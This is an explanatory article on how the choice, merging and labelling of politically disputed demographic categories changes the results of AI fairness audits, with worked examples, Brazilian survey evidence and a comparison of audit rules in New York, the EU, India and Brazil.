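# Fairness audits of AI when the protected groups are politically disputed

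## What does a fairness audit measure, and where do its groups come from?

A fairness audit checks whether an automated system treats some groups of people worse than others. The system might rank job applicants, approve or refuse loans, or pick out welfare claims for fraud investigation. The auditor takes a batch of the system's decisions, sorts the people they affected into groups, and compares how the groups fared. A protected group is one that a law, a rule or the auditor singles out for this comparison, usually by sex, race, religion or origin.

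The hard part of a fairness audit is sorting people into groups when those groups are politically disputed. Belonging to a particular caste in India or racial group in Brazil can qualify someone for a reserved university place or government job, so people argue about which groups exist and who belongs to them. An auditor who uses any list of groups therefore takes a side, knowingly or not.

### The measures

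The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision. If 100 Hispanic women apply for a post and a screening tool selects 40 for an interview, their selection rate is 40%. This example comes from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which implemented a city law requiring yearly bias audits of hiring software.

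The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In one of the city's invented examples, white applicants have the highest rate, with 412 of 797 selected, or 52%. Of 390 black applicants, 170 are selected, or 44%, so their impact ratio is 0.84. The group with the highest rate need not be the majority. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median. Hispanic applicants have the highest rate at 64.2%, while white applicants have a rate of 37.5% and an impact ratio of 0.58.

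Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio of 0.58 would be a warning sign and 0.84 would not. The rule has been in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) since 1978. Under these guidelines, federal agencies will generally take a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact". People who quote the rule tend to leave out its caveats. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

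The caveat about small numbers matters a good deal for minorities. The city's invented applicants include 17 Native American women. The tool selects seven of them, for a ratio of 0.789, which fails the four-fifths rule. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that fixed thresholds produce false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. Ferrara proposes a statistical test adapted to the group's size. The auditor can also use it to calculate how large a gap must be for the data to reveal it.

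The rule's legal standing is currently uncertain. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. By October the EEOC had sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims over unequal results. New York's own rule includes the impact ratio formula, so the calculation would remain there if the federal guidelines were withdrawn.

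Selection rates also depend on which decision the auditor calls favourable. Suppose a welfare agency's model flags 10% of claimants in one group for investigation and 20% in another. If the auditor counts "not flagged" as the favourable decision, the selection rates are 90% and 80% and the impact ratio is 0.89. This is above the threshold, even though people in the second group are twice as likely to be flagged.

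An auditor who knows how people later turned out can instead test for equal error rates, which means the model should turn down deserving people equally often in each group, and likewise for accepting undeserving people. If 100 applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan, and the model refuses 10 of them in one group and 30 in the other, it fails this test whatever the overall approval rates are.

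### From measure to constraint

A developer can turn any of these measures into a constraint, a condition that the model's decisions must meet even if they become less accurate. Without a constraint, a model filling 80 places from two groups of 100 applicants might select 50 from one group and 30 from the other, a ratio of 0.6. If the developer requires a ratio of at least 0.8 and keeps the number of places the same, the smallest change that works is to select 44 and 36. Six people lose a place and six gain one, and who can gain depends on whom the developer counts as a member of the lower-scoring group.

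The developer can do this without access to the model's internals. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes a method that adjusts a closed language model's outputs after they are generated. In several of its experiments, the researchers removed sex and race from the input and had the model estimate them from the rest of the record. A person could therefore fall under the constraint as a member of a group that nobody had asked them about. A bad list of groups makes an ordinary audit's report misleading, but when the measure becomes a constraint, the list affects who gets the job.

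### Attribute, category scheme, assignment rule

To define a protected group, an auditor must choose an attribute, a category scheme and an assignment rule. The attribute is the characteristic used to divide people, such as sex, race or caste. The category scheme is the list of categories for that attribute, and the assignment rule is the procedure for placing each person in one of them.

Consider an invented applicant, Rosa Miller. She was born in Havana to black Cuban parents, lives in New York, and took her husband's surname.

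An audit by sex groups Rosa with women, who do almost as well as men in the city's first example (47% against 48%). An audit by race and ethnicity puts her in a much smaller group, whose results may be quite different. An audit by country of birth would group her with immigrants, but New York's rule does not require one.

If the auditor groups people by race and ethnicity, Rosa's group depends on the category scheme. The city's scheme limits "black" to people who are not Hispanic, and the federal definition of Hispanic includes people of Cuban origin "regardless of race", so she counts as Hispanic. Under a scheme with only black and white, she counts as black. In the city's first example, the Hispanic group has an impact ratio of 0.97 and the black group has one of 0.84.

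Even under the same classification scheme, Rosa's group can depend on how it is assigned. She ticks "Hispanic" on an application form (self-declaration). A stranger going by her photograph would probably call her "black" (observer classification), and software that guesses from her surname would probably label her "white" (proxy inference). Some countries, including India, also use official certificates.

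Many technology platforms have race data for few or none of their users, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026). The paper describes a proxy inference system, already running at full scale, that estimates race and ethnicity as probabilities to check AI systems for fairness. The observer can also be an AI model. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a very large collection of captioned images, researchers built race labels by keeping only the images on which three AI models agreed with each other and with the caption. They wrote that an objectively valid set of race categories is impossible. They also found that agreement differed significantly between categories, so the procedure represents some groups less reliably than others.

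### Where auditors find their groups

Anti-discrimination law usually specifies which attributes are protected, but little else. Article 2 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids distinctions based on race, colour, sex, language and religion, among others, but does not list the races. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compares the attributes named in six international human-rights documents, and in US lending and EU hiring law, with those recorded in 36 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. All of the legal texts protect religion, but none of the datasets recorded it. Three datasets recorded disability or health, but none of the surveyed experiments used that information.

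Audits tend to take their categories from a census or a government form. New York's rule uses those of the EEO-1, a form on which US employers report the make-up of their workforce. An audit that uses an official list has the same gaps as the list. Simson and colleagues noted that the US government classified people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white. An auditor who follows that practice averages the treatment of Arab applicants with that of the white majority.

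Auditors very often use whatever groups the dataset already contains. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica assembled records of its scores from Broward County, Florida, and divided the defendants into six racial categories. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) reports an audit of this data that found black defendants worse off on several measures. It also gives results for Asian and Native American defendants, who account for only 32 and 18 of the 7,214 rows, and attributes the odd figures for both groups to the lack of data.

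*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) is the best count of how researchers choose racial categories, though it covers only papers from 2018 to 2020. Those were the first three years of FAccT, the leading academic conference on fairness in computing. The sample is the 60 full-length FAccT papers whose abstracts dealt with fairness, bias or discrimination and whose text dealt with race. The lead author coded each one line by line for how it defined race, what reasons it gave, and how it handled people of mixed race.

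Of the 60 papers, 36 treated race formally, and 12 of these left the categories abstract for users of the method to fill in. The remaining 24 named specific categories, using 14 different schemes. Eleven papers compared only black and white people, three used white and non-white, two used black and non-black, and two used skin tone instead of race. Eight papers used more than two racial categories, in nine different schemes, because some papers switched schemes between analyses. All nine schemes included black and white, seven included Hispanic and five included Asian. No paper used the exact list from the US census.

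Only three of the 24 disclosed how they handled people of mixed race: one gave them a "mixed" category, one put them under "other", and one dropped them. Only nine gave any reason for their scheme, and the reasons were often about convenience. Some researchers kept the categories an office had used to collect the data, and others needed exactly two groups because their algorithm could handle no more. In one paper, the data had no protected attribute, so the researchers used the first yes/no column as a stand-in.

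Abdu and colleagues acknowledge that a study of courts and a study of cameras may well need different categories, but they worry that researchers don't explain their choice. Where nobody expects a reason, someone could pick the categories that make a system look fair, and readers would have no way to tell. Only one person coded the papers for the review, so we don't know how far a second reader would have agreed, and the review covers academic papers but not commercial audits. Still, the papers come from a conference devoted to fairness, where one would expect researchers to take the most care.

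Later reviews suggest that little changed, though neither of the two most relevant ones repeats the field-wide count of schemes and reasons. Simson and colleagues looked at 142 papers, 69 of which used the COMPAS data. They could reconstruct how researchers had handled race in 59 of these, and found eight different treatments. Thirty-eight papers discarded some groups, 20 merged groups, and one used all six categories unchanged. In 53 papers, only two groups remained. The review covered papers only up to 2021, but a smaller check of work from 2023 found largely the same habits. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on AI bias from a ten-year span. They found that 57 studied race or ethnicity, often treating the two as the same thing, and that 155 never defined "bias" beyond a mathematical formula. They also criticise the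 field for viewing identity through a Western lens, which leaves an auditor in, say, India or Nigeria with few examples to follow.

### What "politically disputed" means

A category is politically disputed when people with a stake in it disagree about its existence, its boundary, or the benefits attached to it. The dispute over the missing Middle Eastern category is about existence, that is, whether officials should recognise the group on their lists at all. Rosa Miller's case is about a boundary, because nobody doubts that there are black and Hispanic New Yorkers, but people disagree about which of the two groups she should be counted in.

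The American dispute over the EEOC guidelines is about benefits. The Justice Department argues that holding employers liable for unequal results between groups pressures them to discriminate by race, but it does not deny that the groups exist. The dispute has since spread to demographic records. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* recounts that the EEOC voted in July 2026 to publish a proposal to end the requirement that employers report their workplace demographics. If the proposal is adopted, New York's audit rule will refer to a form that employers no longer have to file.

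Some scholars would say that race is always disputed in this sense. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) traces constant political conflict over the meaning of American racial categories since the late nineteenth century. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton, Smart and colleagues, 2019) objects that fairness researchers adopt such categories with little thought for their history or for whether they suit the question. Both papers also object on moral grounds that careless use of the categories can entrench them.

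How much a category is disputed matters more to an auditor than whether it is disputed at all. Age bands are arbitrary too, and a choice between 18–25 and 18–29 can shift a result, but hardly anyone has a reason to care which band an applicant falls into. When a university place or a legal claim depends on the category, applicants, officials and employers all have reasons to push for a particular answer. Errors in the data then tend to favour somebody, and collecting more data won't average them out.

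## How much does the result change when the categories change?

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a post and a screening tool picks 460 of them for interview. The tool selects 300 of the 600 applicants in the majority, group A, a selection rate of 50%. In the three smaller groups, it selects 90 of the 200 applicants in B1 (45%), 20 of the 100 in B2 (20%) and 50 of the 100 in B3 (50%).

If the application form has only two boxes, A and B, the auditor sees that 160 of the 400 applicants in B were selected, a rate of 40%. The impact ratio is 0.80, which only just meets the four-fifths rule. If the form has four boxes, the same applicants and decisions give B2 an impact ratio of 0.40, which clearly fails the rule.

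### Merging and splitting

The selection rate of a merged group is the average of the rates of its parts, weighted by their size:

merged rate = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + n₃r₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

The selection rate for B is the average of the rates for its parts, weighted by the number of applicants in each part, which gives (200 × 45% + 100 × 20% + 100 × 50%) / 400 = 40%.

A merged group's selection rate is an average of its parts' rates, so it is higher than the worst-off part's rate whenever the parts differ. The gap widens as that part's share of the group shrinks or as the other parts do better. B2 makes up a quarter of B, so if everyone else in B did as well as A, B2's impact ratio could fall to 0.20 before B failed. If B2 made up only a fifth of B, the tool could reject all its members and B would still pass. Merging does no harm when the parts have similar rates, but an auditor who has only the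 merged data can't check whether they do.

The table gives the lowest impact ratio under six ways of grouping the same 1,000 people.

| Groups in the audit | Lowest impact ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|
| A; B1, B2 and B3 together | 0.80 | pass |
| A; B1 and B2 together; B3 | 0.73 | fail |
| A; B1; B2 and B3 together | 0.70 | fail |
| A; B1 and B3 together; B2 | 0.40 | fail |
| A; B1; B2; B3 | 0.40 | fail |
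| A and B2 together; B1 and B3 together | 0.98 | pass |

Of the five ways to group the B applicants among themselves, only merging them all into one group passes. The last row instead counts B2 as part of the majority, much as the US government did with people of Middle Eastern origin. B2's rejections then lower the majority's acceptance rate to slightly below that of the remaining minority applicants, and the gap nearly disappears.

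Merging matters even more once a developer turns the measure into a constraint. To raise B's rate from 40% to 45%, the tool has to select 20 more people from B. It can usually do this with the least loss of accuracy by taking the highest scorers among those it rejected, and none of them has to come from B2. Some Indian states have subdivided their quota lists over similar complaints that better-placed communities take most of the places.

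Splitting groups also has a drawback, because it creates more small groups, where a fixed threshold raises false alarms. Suppose an audit covers ten groups of 100 applicants, and every applicant has a 50% chance of selection. About one audit in six would find at least one group selected at less than 0.8 times that rate. With ten groups of 20, about three audits in four would. An auditor who keeps splitting will therefore find a failure sooner or later, even if the tool treats everyone alike. B2's result is too extreme to attribute to chance. If 100 people each had a 50% chance of selection, the tool would almost never select as few as 20.

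Splitting a group can also change which group sets the benchmark. If the tool had selected 70 of the 100 applicants in B3, the two-box audit would give B a ratio of 0.90, but the four-box audit would give the majority a failing ratio of 0.71.

Merging groups hides more when the groups differ more from one another. Medicine offers some of the best data on this, because a few hospitals record both broad and narrow groups. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) used 418,000 emergency department visits at one Boston hospital. Patients could describe themselves broadly ("Asian") or more specifically (Chinese, Indian, Korean and so on), giving four broad groups and 26 narrow ones. The researchers tested how well two existing scoring rules and three models of their own predict whether a patient will need a hospital bed,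 will die or need intensive care, or will come back within three days.

The researchers compared how much the models' performance varied among the four broad groups with how much it varied, on average, among the narrow groups inside each one. In nine of the 12 combinations of outcome and performance measure, the variation inside the broad groups was larger, sometimes more than twice as large. For example, predictions of hospital admission were worse for Colombian and Mexican patients than for the "Hispanic/Latino" group as a whole, and better for Salvadoran patients. The hospital's scheme counts Brazilian patients as white, but their predictions were significantly worse than those for white patients overall on all three outcomes. They account for under 1% of the white group's visits, so they barely affect its average.

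Small groups vary more by chance, so Movva and colleagues also shrank the broad groups to the size of the narrow ones and repeated the comparison. Variation inside the groups was still larger in the same nine combinations. I trust the general finding more than the exact count. The data come from one hospital, and 92% of white and 83% of black patients gave no narrower group, so most of the variation within those two groups can't be measured. Part of the spread also comes from real differences in how often each group needs a hospital bed. The study measures the accuracy of predictions, so it doesn't show how often merging groups would hide a failed four-fifths test in hiring.

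### When people carry the wrong label

In the comparisons so far, the categories changed but everyone was classified correctly. Results also change when people move from one category to another, and the effect depends heavily on who moves.

Random recording errors can make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. If a clerk accidentally records 50 randomly chosen members of A as B2, about 25 of them will be people the tool selected, since A's rate is 50%. The records now show 150 people in B2, with about 45 selected, or 30%. A's rate is still about 50%, so the recorded gap between A and B2 is about 20 percentage points, while the true gap is 30.

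There is a general formula for this. For any two groups a and b:

observed gap = true gap × [P(truly a | recorded a) − P(truly a | recorded b)]

Each recorded group can include people who truly belong to a and people who truly belong to b. If p is the share of people recorded as a who truly belong to a, q is the share of people recorded as b who truly belong to a, and r(a) and r(b) are the true selection rates, then the rate for people recorded as a is p × r(a) + (1 − p) × r(b). The rate for people recorded as b is q × r(a) + (1 − q) × r(b). The measured gap is the difference between these rates, (p − q) × (r(a) − r(b)). In the clerk's case, everyone recorded as A is truly A, so p is 1, and a third of those recorded as B2 are truly A, so q is 1/3. The measured gap is therefore two-thirds of the true gap.

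In this formula, p is larger than q as long as the labels are better than guesswork. Random labeling mistakes then shrink the measured gap but don't reverse it, so an auditor who finds a 20-point gap in carelessly kept records can treat that as the minimum size of the true gap. If p and q are equal, the labels carry no information and the measured gap is zero.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, applied the same identity to training. A developer who wants a true gap of at most 6 points, and whose labels shrink gaps by a third, should hold the recorded gap to 4. This requires estimates of the error rates, which Lamy and colleagues obtained from the unreliable data itself using existing methods. Their result concerns differences between groups, and ratios don't shrink by the same factor. The clerk's errors, for example, moved B2's impact ratio from 0.40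 to 0.60. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) extends the approach to ratios and to attributes with more than two categories, which is closer to what an audit of caste or ethnicity would need.

All of this depends on people with the wrong label faring the same as people with the right one within each true group. A clerk's typing errors meet that condition, at least roughly.

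Now suppose that 50 members of A, all selected by the tool, declare themselves B2. B2 then has 150 recorded members, 70 of them selected, so its selection rate rises from 20% to about 47%. A is left with 550 people, 250 of them selected, or about 45%. B3 has the highest rate, at 50%, so B2's impact ratio is now 0.93, and every group passes. The tool's decisions have not changed, and the 100 people who were in B2 from the start still have a selection rate of 20%. Even 34 such people would be enough to get B2 over the threshold.

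The formula fails here. The recorded gap is about 1 point in B2's favour. An auditor who knew that a third of the people in B2 had switched, and assumed they had switched at random, would divide that gap by two-thirds and conclude that the tool favours B2 by nearly 2 points, when it actually favours the other group by 30 points.

People who change their label for a reason are rarely a random sample of their group. If a place is reserved for B2, the members of A who gain from switching are those who would miss an ordinary place but could win a reserved one. They also need to know the rules and be willing to try. Some of them get a place because they switched, so the outcome depends directly on the recorded label, which the condition rules out. In that case, real members of B2 lose places while their group's results in the audit improve.

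The error can also go in the other direction. If 50 rejected members of A adopted the B2 label, perhaps to join a discrimination complaint, B2's rate would fall to 13% and its impact ratio to 0.24, making the gap look larger than it really is. So the auditor has to know both how many people switched and how the tool treated them.

### What Brazilian surveys found

The formula also assumes that everyone has a true group. That is reasonable when the errors are a clerk's typing mistakes, but less so for race in Brazil, where people describe themselves mainly by appearance and the census offers a brown or mixed category, pardo, between white and black. Several researchers have used surveys that recorded the same people's race in more than one way, so any difference in the results comes from the classification alone.

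The widest comparison is in *Measures of "Race" and the Analysis of Racial Inequality in Brazil* (Bailey, Loveman and Muniz, 2012), which uses six measures from a 2002 national survey. The journalist Linda Besner described them in the magazine Hazlitt, in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Race*. The sample was 2,330 people in 102 municipalities. Respondents classified themselves as white, brown or black, and interviewers classified them the same way. The researchers then merged the brown answers into black. Respondents also had to choose between only white and black, classify themselves by their parents' colour, and say which of eight photographs they most resembled.

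About 70% of Brazilians were white when people had to choose between white and black, and about 40% were white under the rule that anyone with a black or brown parent is black. People classified themselves the same way interviewers did about three-quarters of the time. The earnings gap between racial groups was larger under the interviewers' classifications than under people's own.

*Preto no branco?* (Muniz, 2012) compares how four of the methods classified the same people in one survey. Half of them stayed in the same category under all four. Of those who called themselves white, 54% stayed white under every method, compared with 51% for brown and 23% for black. When people had to choose between white and black, the brown group, which was 37% of the sample, split almost evenly, with 17 points going to white and 20 to black. Brazilian policy merges brown and black into a single category,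 negro, so nearly half of the brown people in that category would choose white if they had to pick one of the two.

Loveman, Muniz and Bailey (2012) found in *Brazil in black and white?* that merging a middle category and abolishing it have different effects on measured inequality. They used survey data to examine what would happen if the census dropped "brown". Brazil appeared whiter and more unequal, because many of the better-off brown respondents moved into the white category.

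The same effect could occur in the running example. Suppose the form drops the B1 box and its 200 applicants have to choose between A and a general B category. If they all chose B, the impact ratio would be 0.80, as before. But suppose 100 of them choose A, including 70 whom the tool selected, and the other 100, including 20 selected, choose B. A's selection rate rises to 53%, B's falls to 30%, and the impact ratio drops to 0.57, even though nobody lied or tried to manipulate the result.

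Changing only who classifies people by race can change the measured pay gap between racial groups. The clearest figures are in *Does it Matter Who Answers the Race Question?* (Telles and Lim, 1998), which analyzed 4,000 people from a 1995 survey of Brazilian cities. Interviewers recorded each person's race before asking any questions, and respondents also gave their own. After adjusting for age, schooling, sex, region and city size, white people earned 26% more than brown people by the interviewers' classification and 17% more by self-declaration. The gap between brown and black people hardly changed (13% against 12%).

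In Brazil, brown people earned 79% of what white people did when interviewers assigned race and 85% when respondents classified themselves. The four-fifths rule applies to selection and nobody requires it for pay, but an auditor who used its 80% threshold here would fail Brazil only under the interviewers' labels.

Telles and Lim prefer the interviewers' labels because, they argue, employers discriminate according to what they see. That seems right for audits of how interviewers or camera-based systems treat people. The argument is weaker for software that processes forms without photos, where a declared category or a surname may be the only information available. Their interviewers were also mostly white and fairly well educated. Telles and Lim count this as an advantage, since such people tend to make the decisions that affect pay, but different interviewers might have produced a different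 gap.

### When the changes cancel out

There is good evidence that reclassification sometimes makes no difference. In *Does race response shift impact racial inequality?*, Muniz and Bailey (2022) used Brazil's Monthly Employment Survey, which returned to the same households in the country's six largest metropolitan areas. They linked 400,046 people's records from two interviews nine months apart, between 2002 and 2012, and grouped brown and black respondents as nonwhite.

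Between the interviews, 16% of people changed category, but the measured pay gap was almost the same. White workers earned 1.77 times as much as nonwhite workers by the first set of answers and 1.78 times as much by the second.

One reason is that the flows were nearly equal, with 8.08% of the sample moving from nonwhite to white and 7.93% moving the other way. According to the published totals, people in the two flows also earned almost the same, about 7.7 reais an hour for those who moved from white to nonwhite and 7.8 for those who moved the other way.

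Muniz and Bailey then simulated flows in one direction only, and the ratio still hardly changed. It was 1.78 if people moved only towards white and 1.82 if they moved only towards nonwhite. This seems to be because the people who switched earned more than those who were nonwhite in both interviews (6.2 reais an hour) and less than those who were white in both (12.2). When they leave the white group, its average rises because it loses some of its lowest earners. The nonwhite average rises too, because the newcomers earn more than most of the people they join. Since both averages move in the same direction, the ratio between them changes little.

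Another Brazilian study found similar results. In *Classificatory volatility and (in)consistency of racial inequality*, Muniz and Bastos (2017) report smoking rates for 3,136 adults in the southern city of Pelotas. The rates were 25.9% for white residents and 31.2% for black residents when interviewers assigned race, and 25.8% and 31.0% when residents classified themselves. Muniz and Bastos also simulated the whole country classifying race as people do in the north or in the south. White incomes were 2.6 times black incomes under the northern pattern and 2.5 times under the southern one.

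I find one of Muniz and Bastos's arguments less convincing. Muniz (2016), in *Inconsistências e consequências da variável raça para a mensuração de desigualdades*, dropped everyone whose racial category changed with the method of classification and found little effect on racial inequality. Muniz and Bastos report that the share of inequality in consumption that lies between racial groups rose from 11% to 18%. The change wasn't statistically significant, but the survey had fewer than 2,400 respondents, and a rise of more than half is hardly evidence of no effect. They accept that the matter is unsettled and cite the larger pay gaps that Telles and Lim found when interviewers classified people's race.

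Together, the Brazilian studies make it hard to argue that racial inequality there is an artefact of how people are classified, because white people fare better under every method. But an auditor usually needs to know only whether one system's ratio falls above or below a threshold, and the conditions that kept the Brazilian figures stable may well be absent.

The first is a balance between the flows from one category to another. Nobody gained a job or a university place by changing an answer in the employment survey, so people had little reason to move mainly in one direction. Even without such a reward, one flow can exceed the other over a longer period. Freeman, Telles and Goldberg (2024) note in *The changing relationship between racial identity and skin color in Brazil* that nonwhite Brazilians have recently become the majority for the first time since the nineteenth century, mostly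 because people reclassified themselves.

Group size also matters. In the employment survey, the white and nonwhite groups made up 57% and 43% of the sample, so similar rates of switching moved similar numbers of people in each direction. In the running example, if 5% of A and 5% of B2 swapped labels at random, 30 people would enter B2 and only 5 would leave. This would raise B2's rate from 20% to 27% even though nobody switched strategically. Auditors can't assume that switches between a small group and a large one will cancel out, and small groups are often the ones they most need to measure accurately.

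The result also depends on how the switchers' outcomes compare with those of the two groups. The Brazilians who changed category had earnings between those of the two groups. The 50 strategic switchers from A had all received the favourable decision, so they were above the average of both the group they left and the group they joined. Their move lowers A's rate and raises B2's, which narrows the gap. Any benefit that goes to the winners of a competition will tend to attract switchers of this kind.

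Finally, a tiny change can alter the verdict when an audit uses a threshold. A pay ratio of 1.82 instead of 1.77 doesn't change anyone's view of Brazil. But in the running example, the impact ratio is exactly 0.80 with the B groups merged, and one more rejection among the 400 would have lowered it to 0.795, which fails.

An auditor with only one set of records can't tell a random error from a strategic one, because the label looks the same either way. Muniz and Bailey could see who had changed categories, and what they earned, only because they had two records for each person.

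## Which categories do audit rules prescribe, and how can a company exploit them?

An auditor who tests a company's software usually depends on the company's records, and the company decided when to ask applicants about their race and which answers to offer. New York City's law takes some of these choices away from the company by fixing the categories. The EU's AI Act, India's telecom standard for AI fairness and Brazil's AI bill leave most of these choices open. An audit under these rules could cover caste or region, which New York's list omits, but a company also has more room to make choices that produce a good result.

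### New York City's fixed list

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The law takes its categories from the federal EEO-1 form, which has two sexes and seven racial and ethnic groups. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each of the 14 combinations.

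The city describes these calculations as a minimum, so an auditor may add groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all, and found that nearly all kept strictly to the required categories. People who run such audits also see this as a weakness. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list demographic inclusiveness among the problems they met at the audit firm Eticas.

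Several contested groups have no category of their own in this list. An applicant from a Dalit community, which Indian society once treated as untouchable, falls under "Asian" along with a high-caste applicant. If a tool favoured one over the other, the audit could not detect it. Applicants of Arab or Iranian origin count as white on the form, although a 2024 revision of the federal race standard gave them their own category. Members of all Native American tribes share one category, which excludes an indigenous Mexican who ticks "Hispanic". The list also has no category for region.

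The auditor reports how many applicants have an unknown race or sex, but leaves them out of the calculations. In guidance to employers, the city also forbids guessing the missing information from proxies such as surnames, so the audit covers only people who gave an answer.

The auditor may also omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must then justify the omission and give the group's selection rate and number of applicants. In the city's example, three of the 14 combinations fall below 2%. One is Native American women, whose ratio of 0.789 is the only one of the 14 below 0.8. If the auditor leaves them out, the lowest remaining ratio is 0.806 and the tool appears to pass. Readers could still calculate the missing ratio from the published selection rates, but few job applicants would.

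New York's rule is unlikely to change soon. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the year to June 2027, lists no amendment to the rule among its planned changes to consumer-protection rules. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

The EEOC's proposal to end workforce reporting could do more damage. The law defines its categories as those that employers must report on the federal form. If that requirement ends, an employer could argue that the law no longer covers any categories. Because this definition is in the law itself, the city council would probably have to amend it.

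### The EU, India and Brazil

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It does not list the groups to compare. To check for these biases, a provider would need data about people's ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, which EU data protection law generally forbids processing.

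Article 10(5) makes an exception that allows a provider to use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The exception doesn't require providers to collect sensitive data, so a provider that has never asked about ethnicity may have no way to compare ethnic groups.

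In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would loosen this exception. The package would replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary" and extend the exception to AI systems that are not high-risk and to the companies that use them. The EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the stricter test. The Commission also proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. For hiring tools, they would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

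Neither version of the exception specifies which categories to use. The EU's list of sensitive data doesn't include caste, though caste might count as ethnic origin or religion. It doesn't include regional origin within a country either. A provider also can't always borrow an official list. France, for example, has no census categories for ethnicity.

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, published a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems in 2023. Assessors judge the risk of bias, choose measures and thresholds, and then test the system. The standard largely lets them decide which attributes matter. Article 15 of India's constitution forbids discrimination by religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth, so caste and region are obvious candidates. But an assessor who picks caste still has to choose the categories. Testing the Scheduled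 Castes or the Scheduled Tribes as a single group would hide any differences among the many communities on each list.

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill, as introduced in 2023, defines discrimination using a list of personal characteristics that includes geographic origin, race, colour and ethnicity. Unlike New York's list, it would cover a tool that marks down applicants from Brazil's poorer north-east. But it does not divide these characteristics into categories, so a company could compare white applicants with the merged negro category and never test whether black applicants do worse than brown ones. In Telles and Lim's survey, black workers earned 12% to 13% less than brown workers, so the distinction may well matter.

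### What the US federal retreat changes

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge practices that look neutral but have unequal results. The Justice Department's opinion and the EEOC's proposal to withdraw its guidelines go further.

An employer that voluntarily audited its tools to prepare for an EEOC investigation now has less reason to do so. New York's requirement and the right to sue remain, so demand for audits now comes mainly from cities, states, private lawsuits and customers abroad.

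*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) suggests that employers kept audits private because a ratio below 0.8 could help the EEOC or a private plaintiff build a case. The EEOC is now a smaller threat, which could remove one reason for hiding bad results, but private plaintiffs can still use published audits. If the Justice Department's view prevails, an employer that adjusts its tool after a bad audit might also be accused of discriminating by race. It is hard to say whether employers will publish more audits or fewer as a result.

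### What an audited company can choose

A hypothetical employer has 2,000 applicants in four groups. Groups C and D each have 30 applicants, or 1.5% of the total. The table shows the impact ratios when the auditor counts everyone, when the auditor drops groups below 2%, and when the employer collects the labels late. The tool makes the same decisions in all three cases.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Everyone counted | Small groups dropped | Labels collected late |
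|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,440 | 720 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| B | 500 | 210 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| D | 30 | 10 | 0.50 | – | 0.88 |

**Dropping small groups.** When all four groups are counted, three fail the four-fifths rule. If the auditor drops C and D, the remaining groups pass. This removes D's poor result, but also C's good one, which was the benchmark for the others. B's ratio rises from 0.63 to 0.84 although B's own results are the same.

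The 2% exclusion has a reasonable defence. If every applicant had a 50% chance of selection, a group of 30 would do as badly as D about one time in 20, and as well as C equally often. It seems harsh to fail the majority group because 20 of the 30 people in C did well. Wright and colleagues report that the city adopted the exclusion to address concerns about distorted results from small samples.

A group's share of applicants is a poor measure of how noisy its selection rate is. In an audit of 500,000 applicants, the exclusion would cover a group of 9,000, even though the auditor could measure its selection rate very precisely. In the city's "culture fit" example, with 168 applicants, it would not cover a group of four. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum share, and an auditor could report a range for a small group's ratio instead of leaving it out.

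The other common defence is privacy. If only one Native American woman applied, her group's selection rate would reveal whether she was selected. This is a good reason to suppress small numbers, but New York's exclusion removes only the impact ratio. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, which would reveal her result.

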